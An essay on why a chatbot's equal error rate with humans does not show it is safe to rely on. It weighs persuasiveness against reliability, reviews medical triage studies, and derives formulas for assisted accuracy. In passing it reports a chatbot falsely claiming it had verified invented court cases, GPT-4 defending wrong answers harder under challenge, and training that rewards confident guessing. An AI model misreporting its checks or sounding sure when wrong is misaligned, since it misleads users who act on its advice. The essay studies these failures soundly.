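# Persuasive but unreliable AI, and why comparing it with human error does not settle whether to rely on it

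## The argument that AI is either trustworthy or no worse than people

Chatbots built on large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text, now answer questions that people used to take to a doctor or a friend. OpenAI reports that over 230 million people a week use its chatbot, ChatGPT, for health and wellness advice, according to *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), a medical journal editorial. Chatbots make mistakes, and people disagree about how much that should count against relying on them.

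A common defence of relying on them takes the form of a dilemma. Either the AI is trustworthy, and there is nothing to worry about, or it is fallible, and it joins the many fallible people whose advice everyone takes already. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. On any given kind of question, an AI system is either trustworthy or not.
2. If it is trustworthy, relying on it is safe.
3. If it is not trustworthy, it is merely fallible, and so no worse than the fallible people on whom everyone already relies.
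4. Relying on fallible people is acceptable.
5. So relying on the AI is acceptable either way, and costs nothing that people were not paying before.

This argument is a reconstruction from claims that circulate separately, and it would be unfair to attribute all of it to anyone who has made one of them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, came near the third premise in May 2025. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) reports Amodei's suspicion that AI systems hallucinate, or confidently state something false, less often than people do, but "in more surprising ways". He was comparing error rates, and drew no conclusion about whom to rely on. The surprising errors are also a problem for the dilemma, because people have a lifetime's practice at spotting other people's mistakes, and that practice may not help much with mistakes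 that turn up in unfamiliar places.

### The gap in the third premise

The third premise packs two steps into one. The first runs from "not trustworthy" to "wrong no more often than people", which plainly doesn't follow, since a system can be untrustworthy by being much worse than people. A defender can repair this by measurement: put the same questions to the AI and to people, and rely on the AI only where it makes no more mistakes. (Some defenders add that asking more of an AI than of a person is a double standard.)

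Even if the repair works, showing that AI is wrong no more often than people does not show that it does no more harm. A mistake that nobody believes does little damage, so the harm depends on both how often mistakes occur and how often people act on them.

Comparing error rates does not settle whether to rely on a chatbot, because people may follow its advice more often than a person's. Suppose 100 people each ask a question of both a chatbot and a neighbour who used to be a nurse, and each adviser gets 20 answers wrong. Whether the advice is right or wrong, people follow the neighbour half the time and the chatbot nine times in ten. The neighbour's mistakes then mislead 10 people and the chatbot's mislead 18. But people also follow the chatbot's correct answers more often, 72 times against 40, so this is not yet a reason to prefer the neighbour. Whether the extra belief does harm on balance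 depends on what those people would have done without advice. Working that out takes a formula for assisted accuracy, meaning how often a person is right after receiving advice.

A defender might reply that people notice a bad adviser and stop listening, so their trust comes to match its accuracy. That is probably true for some questions. Someone who follows a chatbot's directions to a restaurant that closed last year finds out the same evening. But if a chatbot tells someone to sleep off a headache and they feel fine in the morning, they have learned almost nothing about whether the advice was good.

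### Reliability, persuasiveness, uptake and the human baseline

Suppose a woman with asthma wakes at two in the morning, wheezing, and her inhaler isn't helping. She is inclined to wait until her doctor's surgery opens, but she asks a chatbot whether she needs urgent care.

*Reliability* is how often the chatbot's answers to a given kind of question are correct, and it can differ greatly between kinds. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026, using 60 written cases in 16 variants each. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two instead of going to the emergency department. It never made that mistake in 128 responses to textbook emergencies, such as stroke and anaphylaxis.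 The 64 responses came from four written cases covering two conditions, and a severe asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) responded to the 52% figure in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They ran one version of each of the 60 cases through six general-purpose models of early 2026, whose answers fell within the accepted range 81.8% of the time. On the four emergency cases, the models recommended too little urgency in 8 of 48 responses, all on one version of the asthma case. The answer format also mattered. On an asthma case the team wrote separately, three models scored between 0% and 24% when they had to pick a letter and 100% when they could answer in prose, although prose answers did slightly worse than letters across the 60 original cases. The team did not retest ChatGPT Health, but it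 scored 80.0% on the same 60 versions in the original study's data. So 52% is a poor estimate of the chance that a chatbot will miss an emergency. Both papers still show that a system can do very well on most emergencies and badly on the one that the woman with asthma happens to have.

*Persuasiveness* is how far an answer moves a person towards it, whether or not it is correct. *Uptake* measures this as the share of people who switch to the advice after initially disagreeing with it. If a hundred wheezing people had planned to stay in bed, a chatbot told them all to go to hospital, and sixty went, uptake would be 60%. *Selective uptake* is uptake that differs between correct and incorrect advice, as one would hope. *Overreliance* is following the AI when it is wrong and one's own answer was right, though usage varies. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) counts any acceptance of incorrect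 advice as over-reliance, whatever the person thought beforehand, and pairs it with under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice.

Two studies differ on how well people can tell good medical advice from bad when it comes from a chatbot. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people fifteen chatbot answers about symptoms such as chest pain and rashes. Depending on the case, 62% to 87% of participants judged an accurate answer to be accurate, and 11% to 36% judged an inaccurate answer to be accurate. That is a fair amount of discernment, but the cases were hypothetical and no clinician checked which answers were accurate. *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* found much less discernment. Its 300 participants rated AI answers that physicians had marked as low in accuracy about as highly as answers from real doctors. The difference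 may be partly because Denecke and Gabarron asked an AI to write wrong answers on purpose, and deliberate mistakes may be easier to spot than those a model makes while producing its best answer. Neither study measured uptake in the strict sense, because participants rated answers without first committing to one of their own.

The *human baseline* is human performance on the same task, used as the standard that an AI must meet. It depends on which human is chosen. For the woman with asthma, it could be her own judgement at two in the morning, or that of a nurse on a telephone line or an emergency doctor. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the United Kingdom, who had to choose a level of care on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three 2024 chatbots working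 alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time on average, compared with about 43% for the participants. Those chatbots therefore did better than a baseline of lay people. The study can't compare them with doctors, because doctors wrote the answer key.

Putting reliability and persuasiveness together gives four cases.

| | Low persuasiveness | High persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| **High reliability** | The chatbot correctly recommends the emergency department and she stays in bed. Good advice goes to waste, but she is no worse off than if she had not asked. | She goes in when she should and waits when she safely can. This is the "trustworthy" half of the dilemma. |
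| **Low reliability** | The chatbot is often wrong and she often ignores it, as she might ignore a neighbour. This is the "fallible" half of the dilemma. | **The case the dilemma omits.** The chatbot is often wrong and she believes it anyway, including on nights when her own first thought was right. |

"High" and "low" are relative. Reliability of 80% is high compared with a layperson's guess but would be alarming in an emergency doctor. A sensible benchmark for persuasiveness is how readily the user would follow the same advice from a person. The same chatbot can also be in the top row for strokes and the bottom row for asthma, and the user may not be able to tell which from the tone of its answer.

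Philosophers have started to write about the case this argument omits. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*, concerns AI that is "super-persuasive but not super-truthful". It argues that AI will become far more persuasive than people, and that such systems may plausibly not be reliably truthful. The main harm, on this account, is that once persuasive arguments for false conclusions are common, finding an argument convincing is no longer much of a reason to accept it. This weakens people's grounds even for beliefs they reached through good arguments.

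Dylan Walsh, writing for MIT Sloan, describes a study that gives an early glimpse of how a system might end up in that cell. In the study, 72 management consultants tried to check the answers of GPT-4, now an old OpenAI model. Walsh reports that the harder the consultants pushed back, the more intensely the model's replies defended the original answer. Because a more intense defence doesn't necessarily persuade, this is evidence about the model's behaviour more than about what the consultants ended up believing.

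### Three comparisons inside "no worse than humans"

"No worse than humans" can refer to at least three different measurements, and an AI can match people on one while doing worse on another.

Most tests of AI compare the AI alone with a human alone, and AI now does well on many of them. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) rates AI as strong at diagnosis but doctors as still better at weighing treatment options. Bean and colleagues' result of 56.3% for unaided chatbots, against roughly 43% for lay people, also comes from this kind of test.

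A person who asks an AI for advice and then decides needs to know whether people do better with the AI than without it. Bean and colleagues measured this too, by randomly assigning participants to use one of the three chatbots or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. People with a chatbot chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group. They did worse at naming a relevant medical condition, with the odds of success 1.76 times higher in the control group.

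Much of that result belongs in the top left of the table, where people don't use good advice, and it should not be read as over-persuasion. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, yet fewer than 34.5% of the participants' final answers included one. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the user's first message also left out information the chatbot needed. The result still shows that a strong AI does not necessarily leave its users better off.

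For doctors, the record is mixed and perhaps improving. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews three randomised trials. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although GPT-4 alone performed strongly. A second trial by the same group found higher scores on patient-care tasks, but doctors took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI assistance improved diagnosis over conventional resources, though doctors and AI together did not automatically beat the AI alone. Patients may benefit too. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues in which an AI symptom-assessment platform made patients less uncertain and their use of health services more appropriate. The woman with asthma might well gain from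 such a tool.

When someone would otherwise phone a human adviser, the relevant comparison is between that adviser and the AI. Persuasiveness matters here because people can follow one adviser more often than another who is equally accurate. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate a policy statement from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rate it again. AI shifted agreement 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. Its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed. Because the statements concerned political opinions, the experiment measured persuasiveness and not accuracy.

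*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) comes closer to connecting the two. Participants judged AI advisers to be more persuasive and more reliable than human ones, but the advantage of arguing for the true answer was clearest among the human advisers. If that holds up, it weakens the dilemma, because it would mean that an AI's persuasiveness depends less on whether its advice is true. The same experiment also gives the dilemma's defender some support, since a helpful track record made AI advisers more persuasive but had no such effect for human ones. People were therefore paying some attention to how the AI had served them before.

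The dilemma's conclusion is about the harm of relying on AI, which depends on the alternative. If the woman would otherwise decide by herself, the relevant comparison is between how well she decides with the chatbot and without it. If she would otherwise ring a nurse, the comparison is between the chatbot and the nurse. The score of an AI working alone is enough to settle the question only where nobody evaluates its answer before it is acted on, yet this is the score defenders most often have.

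### Why the power to convince might outrun reliability

AI in late 2026 is very capable, and most people would do well to follow it on many kinds of question. The objection to the dilemma is consistent with this, because it requires only that AI be more persuasive than reliable on some questions. The useful work is finding out which ones.

The way companies train chatbots gives some reason to expect convincing mistakes. A model first learns to predict text. Developers then collect human judgements, typically by asking people to compare two answers and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict those choices, and the developers adjust the chatbot until its answers score well. The answer that looks better usually is better, so this training can make a chatbot more accurate as well as more agreeable. But raters can reward only what looks right to them. When they cannot check an answer,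 they rate a convincing mistake as highly as a correct answer, so the training favours answers that convince. Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can mark the result and a confident manner doesn't help. The gap between how convincing a chatbot is and how accurate it is should therefore be widest where checking is slow or impossible.

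The way models are scored can add to the problem. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that standard training and tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, so a model that always answers can outscore one that sometimes admits it can't tell. The company reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than its earlier models but still does so. Klein, an interviewee in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), takes a harsher view, calling these systems "plausibility engines" and arguing that optimising for anything other than truth will erode the truth. That seems too strong. Users generally want correct answers, so rewarding what pleases them often rewards accuracy too. It fails to do so mainly when users can't tell whether an answer is correct.

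## The case for judging AI by human standards, and its limits

Every adviser makes mistakes, so someone who turns down an imperfect AI has to rely on an imperfect person or on nobody. If the AI makes fewer mistakes than its replacement, turning it down reduces accuracy. That is the best reason for judging AI by the human baseline. Economists call it the "nirvana fallacy" to compare a real, flawed option with an unattainable ideal, and AI in Society's *Stop Comparing AI to Humans Who Do Not Exist, or Nirvana Fallacy* (2026) applies the term to critics of AI. A chatbot may comment on a student's essay less well than an experienced teacher would, but many students get no comments at all, and for them the fair comparison is between a chatbot's comments and none.

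In *Robophobia*, Woods collects evidence that people often get this comparison wrong. Patients tend to prefer a human diagnosis to a computer's even when told that the computer is more effective. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Phoenix, Arizona's governor shut the programme down, while 1,010 deaths in crashes with human drivers in 2018 brought no comparable change of policy. These counts are poor evidence about safety without the miles driven on each side, but the responses show how differently people react. This distrust may persist even if the technology improves. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future* describes research by Berkeley Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, who suggest that people may refuse even the best possible algorithm in uncertain fields such as investing, where algorithms already forecast better than people.

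Much of Woods' evidence concerns which adviser people would choose before getting any advice, so it does not refute the worry that AI convinces people too often. A patient who would rather see a doctor may still believe a chatbot after reading its answer. Woods also grants that people sometimes rely too much on machines they distrusted at first.

### Tasks where counting errors is enough

The human baseline works best where a machine does a whole task alone and someone counts the results. Suppose a post office sorts a million letters a week, and its staff misroute 2% of them while a machine would misroute 1%. Switching to the machine would prevent 10,000 errors a week. The machine doesn't have to persuade anyone, so its persuasiveness can't do any harm. The post office only needs to check that the staff and the machine sorted the same mix of letters and that the machine's mistakes aren't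 worse than the staff's.

Those checks can be hard to satisfy. Woods cites Tesla's own reports of one crash or similar event for every 3.34 million miles driven with its semi-autonomous features on, compared with one for every 492,000 miles in the United States generally. The figures are old, and the Tesla drivers supervised the car and chose which roads were suitable for the features. Because the figures compare people assisted by a machine with people in general, they can't show how safely the machine would drive alone.

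Conversable Economist's *The Benefits and Dangers of Decision Making by Algorithm* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on research into bail decisions, in which algorithms outperformed 90% of judges. The best 10% of judges outperformed the algorithms, apparently because they had private information and used it. A court that required every judge to follow the algorithm would therefore make its best judges' decisions worse. Outcomes are also harder to measure than they are with letters, since nobody finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

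Some philosophers think accuracy would not be enough even if everyone could measure it. Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that a person facing life in prison deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what is at stake for them, even if human experts agree with the AI's verdict. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers have a duty of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using an opaque system can violate it. These are serious objections to replacing judges, but they have less force against a chatbot that advises someone about her own wheezing, because she still makes the decision and mainly needs the advice to be right.

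### The double-standard argument

An AI system is opaque when nobody can trace how it reaches its decisions, and many regulators and ethicists want AI to be less so. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that this demand holds machines to a standard that no human meets. Hill (2024), in *Against the double standard argument in AI ethics*, restates their case as two premises and a conclusion, roughly as follows:

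1. Opaque AI is no less transparent than human decision-makers.
2. If so, it is a mistake to demand that opaque AI become more transparent.
3. So it is a mistake to demand this.

The evidence for the first premise is that people understand their own decisions poorly. They often find reasons for a decision after making it. Zerilli and colleagues quote a researcher who thinks that much of a loan officer's decision depends on how much the officer likes the applicant in the first few seconds. They also cite a review of legal research that found prejudicial publicity affects judges about as much as jurors, and they note that a judge who has settled on a fair outcome may then look for a precedent to justify it. The belief that human decisions are easier to follow may be an illusion. According to Young (2022), the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues explain the public's unease about algorithms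 this way.

AI can also produce the sort of reasons people give. An insurer's model might show a driver that they would have qualified for the cheapest rate if they had done no more than 10% of their driving at night. Zerilli and colleagues think this level of explanation is usually all anyone needs, and few people would want a human underwriter's decision explained by a description of the underwriter's brain.

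The second premise rests on a demand for consistency, that a level of transparency good enough for a judge should be good enough for a machine. Zerilli and colleagues defend a fairly modest version, which includes some right to an explanation and standards that rise with the stakes of a decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. They accept that a stricter standard for AI would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, since regulators should then bring out the best in it.

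Hill rejects the second premise. Two decision-makers can be equally opaque even though their hidden processes are likely to produce very different results. Human thinking evolved slowly and in similar environments, so it is fairly stable and uniform. AI systems change quickly, and their developers train them on different data for different goals. Hill cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that an AI might follow its instructions in a strange way that ends with the universe turned into paper clips, which no human decision-maker would choose. Discrimination is a less exotic example. People are racist in predictable ways, Hill argues, while an AI may find new ways of being racist and new ways to hide it, helped by its plausible explanations. Hill denies that this is a double standard, because humans as varied and fast-changing as AI systems would deserve the same suspicion.

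Hill's premise seems right, and accepting it doesn't require believing the paper clip scenario. Hill overstates how safe human thinking is, given the wars and massacres it has led to. A better reason to accept the premise is that people have long experience of how other people go wrong. It is less clear that more transparency is the remedy. If the problem is unfamiliar behaviour, thorough testing might reveal it without anyone looking inside the system. Hill's objection does not seem to have drawn a published reply, but Zerilli and colleagues could make this argument, since they already favour regular independent reviews of how well high-stakes systems perform.

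Zerilli and colleagues cite an experiment that weakens their argument more than they recognize. In a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, people were more willing to let a stranger jump the queue for a photocopier when the stranger gave a reason, even one as empty as having to make copies. Zerilli and colleagues use this to show that demanding justifications doesn't guarantee good ones. But a chatbot can produce a fluent reason for any answer, right or wrong. If people are swayed by any reason at all, giving AI a human level of transparency could make its mistakes more convincing.

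### Why people can afford to listen to fallible advisers

Zerilli and colleagues compare AI with human decision-makers in general. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, thinks the better comparison is with experts, whom laypeople reasonably trust without following their reasoning. On Ross's view, people want transparency mainly as a sign of trustworthiness, and other signs might do instead. At least five other things help people decide when to trust human advisers. Advisers tend to hesitate when unsure, and they acquire reputations. They can lose a job or a lawsuit over bad advice. Their mistakes follow familiar patterns, and when they disagree with one another, the listener knows that somebody is wrong.

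Hesitation is valuable because it marks particular answers as doubtful. Suppose a neighbour answers 100 medical questions, gets 20 wrong, and admits to being unsure about 15 of those 20 and about 10 of the 80 correct ones. Someone who acts only on the confident answers acts on 75 answers, 5 of them wrong. A chatbot that sounds equally sure of everything and gets 10 wrong would mislead the same person 10 times, even though it makes half as many mistakes as the neighbour. It could still be the better adviser, because it would also give them 90 correct answers to act on, compared with the neighbour's 70.

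Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, claim that language models sound as confident when completely wrong as when right. Magnus argues in *On trusting chatbots* that a person who can write like a physicist has usually learned some physics along the way, so fluency is some evidence of knowledge. A chatbot learns the style directly, whether or not the content is right, and its tone doesn't reliably distinguish a guess from a report. Both claims are too sweeping for current chatbots, which sometimes express uncertainty, but they still explain why a confident tone is weaker evidence from a chatbot than from a doctor.

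People also know roughly where to expect human mistakes. Schneier and Sanders observe that someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and that tired people make more mistakes than rested ones. Institutions have built precautions around such patterns. Casinos rotate their dealers, for example, and surgical teams count their instruments. Schneier and Sanders describe AI errors as almost random, so a model might be as likely to get a calculus problem wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats.

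The test of ChatGPT Health, however, suggests that AI mistakes can cluster too, but in places where a user wouldn't think to look. Most of the emergencies it missed were severe asthma attacks, and none were strokes. Such clustering undermines the common practice of checking a source by asking about things one already knows. Magnus points out that it would be an odd coincidence if a human expert's knowledge ran out exactly where the listener's did. But in 2023, ChatGPT could explain a well-known argument in the philosophy of science quite well and then give terrible answers about an obscure related thesis. Similarly, someone who tested ChatGPT Health on strokes would have been wrongly reassured about asthma.

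Reputation carries over better, but companies retrain and adjust their chatbots, sometimes without announcing it. Magnus notes that when a chatbot stops giving an answer that embarrassed its maker, it may have improved generally, or the company may have fixed only that answer. Magnus also argues that a chatbot could never be an authority, because it has a model of what people say and no independent connection to the world they are talking about. That argument was more persuasive in 2023 than it is now, when many chatbots can search for sources and check calculations. In any case, a system can build a good record on a kind of question regardless of how it works internally.

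Liability has so far been awkward to apply to AI. Magnus recounts the 2023 case in which a judge fined two lawyers for citing court opinions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases, which it had no way to consult. It was fair to fine the lawyers who relied on it, since lawyers are responsible for what they file, but a human assistant who invented cases and lied about checking them would also have had a good deal to lose.

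Zerilli and colleagues reply that penalties exist to counter bad human motives, so a machine without such motives doesn't need them. This argument works for bribery and laziness, but less well for a chatbot whose developer earns money when users like its answers. The developer has motives even if the chatbot has none, so the penalties would have to apply to the developer.

A second opinion helps only if the two advisers make different mistakes. Suppose each gets 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 68% of questions, and when they agree they are right 94% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on everything and are right 80% of the time, so the second adviser adds nothing. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once. Schneier and Sanders recommend asking a model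 the same question repeatedly in different words, which a human adviser would tire of. Each view is probably right about a different kind of mistake. Rewording the question exposes mistakes that vary with the wording, but not those the model makes every time. Different companies also train their models on much of the same text, so a second chatbot may repeat the first one's mistake, and so may the chatbots that other people use.

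### What testing can replace

Defenders of the human baseline can fairly reply that people fail in the same ways. Quacks speak without hesitation, and charming doctors can have better reputations than they deserve. AI in Society adds that people mistake fluency for truth and trust experts on subjects outside their expertise. Researchers can also test an AI more thoroughly than they could test a person. A doctor who faced all 960 questions in the ChatGPT Health test would have been exhausted long before the end and started to recognise the cases. A single test of a chatbot also benefits everyone who uses the same version in the same way, whereas testing one doctor reveals little about the next.

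Testing can largely replace reputation. A published score on a thousand realistic cases is much better evidence than a friend's recommendation, provided that someone repeats the test when the company changes the model. Testing can also reveal a system's patterns of error, but only where testers think to look. If a system answers 1,000 independent questions without a mistake, statisticians can be 95% confident that its error rate on questions of that kind is below about 0.3%. That figure doesn't apply to other kinds of question or to other answer formats, and changing the format made a large difference to one asthma case in the follow-up to the ChatGPT Health study. The strange new behaviour that Hill worries about is the hardest to test for, because nobody knows which questions would bring it out.

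Testing can partly show when a chatbot's hesitation, or disagreement between chatbots, is a useful warning of error. Developers can check whether a chatbot is right nine times in ten when it claims to be 90% sure, and train it to do better. But even if it is right 90% of the time overall, the woman with asthma can't tell from that whether tonight's answer is wrong. She needs a warning on that answer and needs to heed it, and researchers can find out whether people do so only by testing them together with the chatbot. Researchers can also measure how often two chatbots fail on the same questions, to work out how useful a second opinion is. If the chatbots nearly always fail together, she would do better to ring a nurse than ask a second chatbot.

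Testing can't replace liability. A study can show that a chatbot misses asthma attacks, but someone still needs a strong reason to fix it, and the study doesn't compensate people the chatbot has already harmed. Zerilli and colleagues want regular performance audits for sensitive work such as medical screening and parole decisions, whether a person or a machine does it. These audits depend on someone having the authority to demand them and to act on bad results.

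Testing also requires an answer key. Doctors can write one for asthma, even if they disagree about some cases, but nobody has one for whether governments should hand major decisions to AI. When a chatbot argues well for one side of that question, readers have no test score to consult.

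## How advice of human-level accuracy can make people less accurate

When a question has a known correct answer, we can calculate how an adviser affects the accuracy of the people who listen. The easiest case has two possible answers. The woman with asthma can go to the emergency department now or wait until morning. She decides, asks the chatbot, and then either keeps her answer or switches. If the chatbot agrees with her, she has no reason to switch, so it can change her answer only when they disagree. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right.

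### A formula for assisted accuracy

Let *h* be the share of questions she gets right on her own, and *a* the share the AI gets right. Let *p* be the share that only the AI gets right, and *q* the share that only she gets right. Her uptake is how often she switches to the AI's answer. Let *uR* be her uptake when only the AI is right, and *uW* her uptake when only her own answer was right.

| | Share of questions | Effect of the advice |
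|---|---|---|
| Both right | *h* − *q* | None. She stays right. |
| Only the AI right | *p* | It corrects her in a fraction *uR* of these cases. |
| Only she right | *q* | It misleads her in a fraction *uW* of these cases. |
| Both wrong | 1 − *h* − *p* | None. She stays wrong. |

She starts at *h*, gains the corrections and loses the cases where the AI misleads her:

assisted accuracy = *h* + *p* × *uR* − *q* × *uW*

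The AI's own accuracy differs from hers only on the questions where they disagree, so *a* = *h* + *p* − *q*.

Researchers who study reliance use a similar accounting. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts disagreements by who was right and whether the person switched. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for assisted accuracy, but also assumes that the person and the AI make their mistakes independently.

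### Equal accuracy, unequal harm

Someone who can't tell good advice from bad switches equally often either way, so she has a single uptake, *u*. The formula then reduces to *h* + *u* × (*a* − *h*), which puts her a fraction *u* of the way from her own accuracy to the AI's, and never outside that range.

Now suppose she has two advisers who are each right 75% of the time, while she is right 80% of the time by herself. If she sides with the first adviser in 20% of the cases where they disagree, her accuracy falls to 79%. If she sides with the second, who is more persuasive, in 80% of such cases, it falls to 76%. The more persuasive adviser therefore lowers her accuracy by four points instead of one. Comparing the advisers' error rates, as the dilemma's third premise does, would miss this difference.

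The same arithmetic can favour the persuasive adviser. In the earlier example, the retired nurse and the chatbot were each right 80% of the time, but people followed the nurse in 50% of cases and the chatbot in 90%. If people adopt the advice at those rates, someone who is right 60% of the time alone would reach 70% with the nurse and 78% with the chatbot, while someone who is right 90% of the time alone would fall to 85% and 81%. Whether persuasiveness does harm therefore depends on how accurate the listener already is. On the many subjects where AI now knows more than most people, most people would gain from being easier to persuade.

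People can also rely more or less on an AI adviser while its error rate, as measured in a laboratory, stays the same. In the lie-detection experiment in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people relied more on AI advisers of low or middling quality when nobody told them how good the adviser was. Telling them did not change how much they relied on the best adviser.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure reliance with a single number, in effect the average uptake across right and wrong advice. They warn against judging people by how far this number is from its ideal value. For instance, if neither the person nor the AI knows anything useful, every level of reliance produces equally poor decisions. The formula gives the same result, since accuracy does not change when *p* equals *q* and people take up right and wrong advice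 at the same rate, whatever that rate is.

We also can't tell much about a person's accuracy from how often she follows an AI overall. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) works out the range for someone who follows an AI two-thirds of the time when the AI is right two-thirds of the time. She is always right if she overrides exactly its mistakes, but right only a third of the time if she overrides only correct answers. The lower figure is half the AI's own accuracy, which raises the question of when advice could make someone less accurate than either she or the AI would be alone.

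### When a person ends up below both

Rearranging the formula gives the answer:

assisted accuracy = [*h* + *uR* × (*a* − *h*)] − *q* × (*uW* − *uR*)

The part in square brackets always lies between *h* and *a*, for the reason given above. If she takes wrong advice no more readily than right advice, then *uW* − *uR* is zero or negative, and subtracting it can't lower the total. Her assisted accuracy is then at least as high as the lower of *h* and *a*. So her accuracy can fall below both only if she takes wrong advice more readily than right advice and the subtracted amount is large enough to bring the total below the lower of the two.

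Suppose a person answers 1,000 questions with advice from an AI. On her own she is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 600 questions, only the AI on 150, only she on 200, and neither on 50. When they disagree, she accepts the AI's advice 50% of the time if it is right and 70% of the time if it is wrong. She therefore gains 75 correct answers and loses 140, which leaves her with 735, or 73.5%. She would have got 800 by ignoring the AI, 750 by always following it, and about 775 by tossing a coin whenever they disagreed.

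Self-doubt tends to make people take right advice more often than wrong advice. In the lie-detection experiment, people switched less when they felt confident and more when a transcript seemed difficult, and people are usually less sure of the answers they get wrong. Most measurements show higher uptake of right advice. Pooling ten datasets, Berger and colleagues found that people took right advice in 34% of disagreements and wrong advice in 20%, which is a gain of about 4.5 percentage points in the formula. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people given plain advice followed it on 67.8% of trials when it was correct and 56.2% when it was not.

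Advice therefore leaves a person less accurate than both the adviser and their own unaided judgment only in special circumstances. One may be when the correct answer sounds wrong. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another with no prize behind it, and the contestant may switch. Switching doubles the chance of winning, but most people are sure that it makes no difference. They will resist a correct explanation, while someone who has only a shaky grasp of the right answer may give it up when a chatbot argues fluently for the intuitive one. Such questions are a minority, but people need advice on them most.

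Another possible cause is an adviser whose confidence is misleading. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) study metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well an AI's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. They derive a formula for the accuracy of an ideal listener, who follows the AI only when its confidence indicates that it is more likely to be right than she is. Suppose she is right 80% of the time on her own. If the AI is also right 80% of the time, but its confidence is higher for a right answer than for a wrong one in only 64% of comparisons, the formula gives her an accuracy of 83% with its advice. If the AI is right only 75% of the time, but its confidence is higher for the right answer in 92% of comparisons, she reaches about 90%. An experiment in which 110 people judged the most common colour among moving dots also produced cases where the less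 accurate AI was the better adviser.

In the well-calibrated pairing, uptake is about 80% for right advice and 13% for wrong advice. If that AI's confidence were reversed, so that it sounded surest when it was wrong, and she still took it at face value, the two uptakes would swap. Her accuracy would drop to about 66%, well below both her unaided accuracy and the AI's. Berger and colleagues describe the same effect using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to measure how well people tell a signal from noise. Their score for telling right advice from wrong is zero for someone who can't tell them apart, and a person can end up less accurate than both the AI and their unaided self only if the score is negative.

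### Counting the same evidence twice

More information never makes an ideal reasoner less accurate, because she can ignore it if it deserves no weight. This is the best theoretical argument for always letting people see an AI's advice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) starts from this ideal and examines how real people depart from it. In its framework, the effect of advice is the value of what the AI adds to a person's own knowledge minus a penalty for using the advice badly, so advice makes people less accurate when the penalty is larger than the value.

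They examine a misuse called correlation neglect, which is treating two overlapping pieces of evidence as independent. The woman with asthma notices that her wheezing seems milder than last time and leans towards waiting. She describes it that way to the chatbot, whose advice also favours waiting. She now feels twice as sure, although both opinions rest on the same impression of her wheezing.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) model this with measurable quantities in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. They represent each party's evidence as a number, positive if it favours one answer, negative if it favours the other, and further from zero the stronger it is. A person who ignores the overlap between her evidence and the AI's multiplies the AI's number by her trust, where 1 is full trust, and adds the result to her own number. A weak enough AI makes her less accurate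 whenever the share of its evidence that she already had is greater than 1 minus half her trust. At full trust, that threshold is half of the AI's evidence.

In this model, improving the AI can make its user less accurate. Suppose someone is right 76% of the time alone, trusts the AI fully, and already has 90% of its evidence. With an AI that is right 56% of the time, she is right 75.7% of the time. With one that is right 65% of the time, she drops to 75.1%, because she counts more evidence twice and little of the AI's evidence is new to her. Further improvement eventually helps her.

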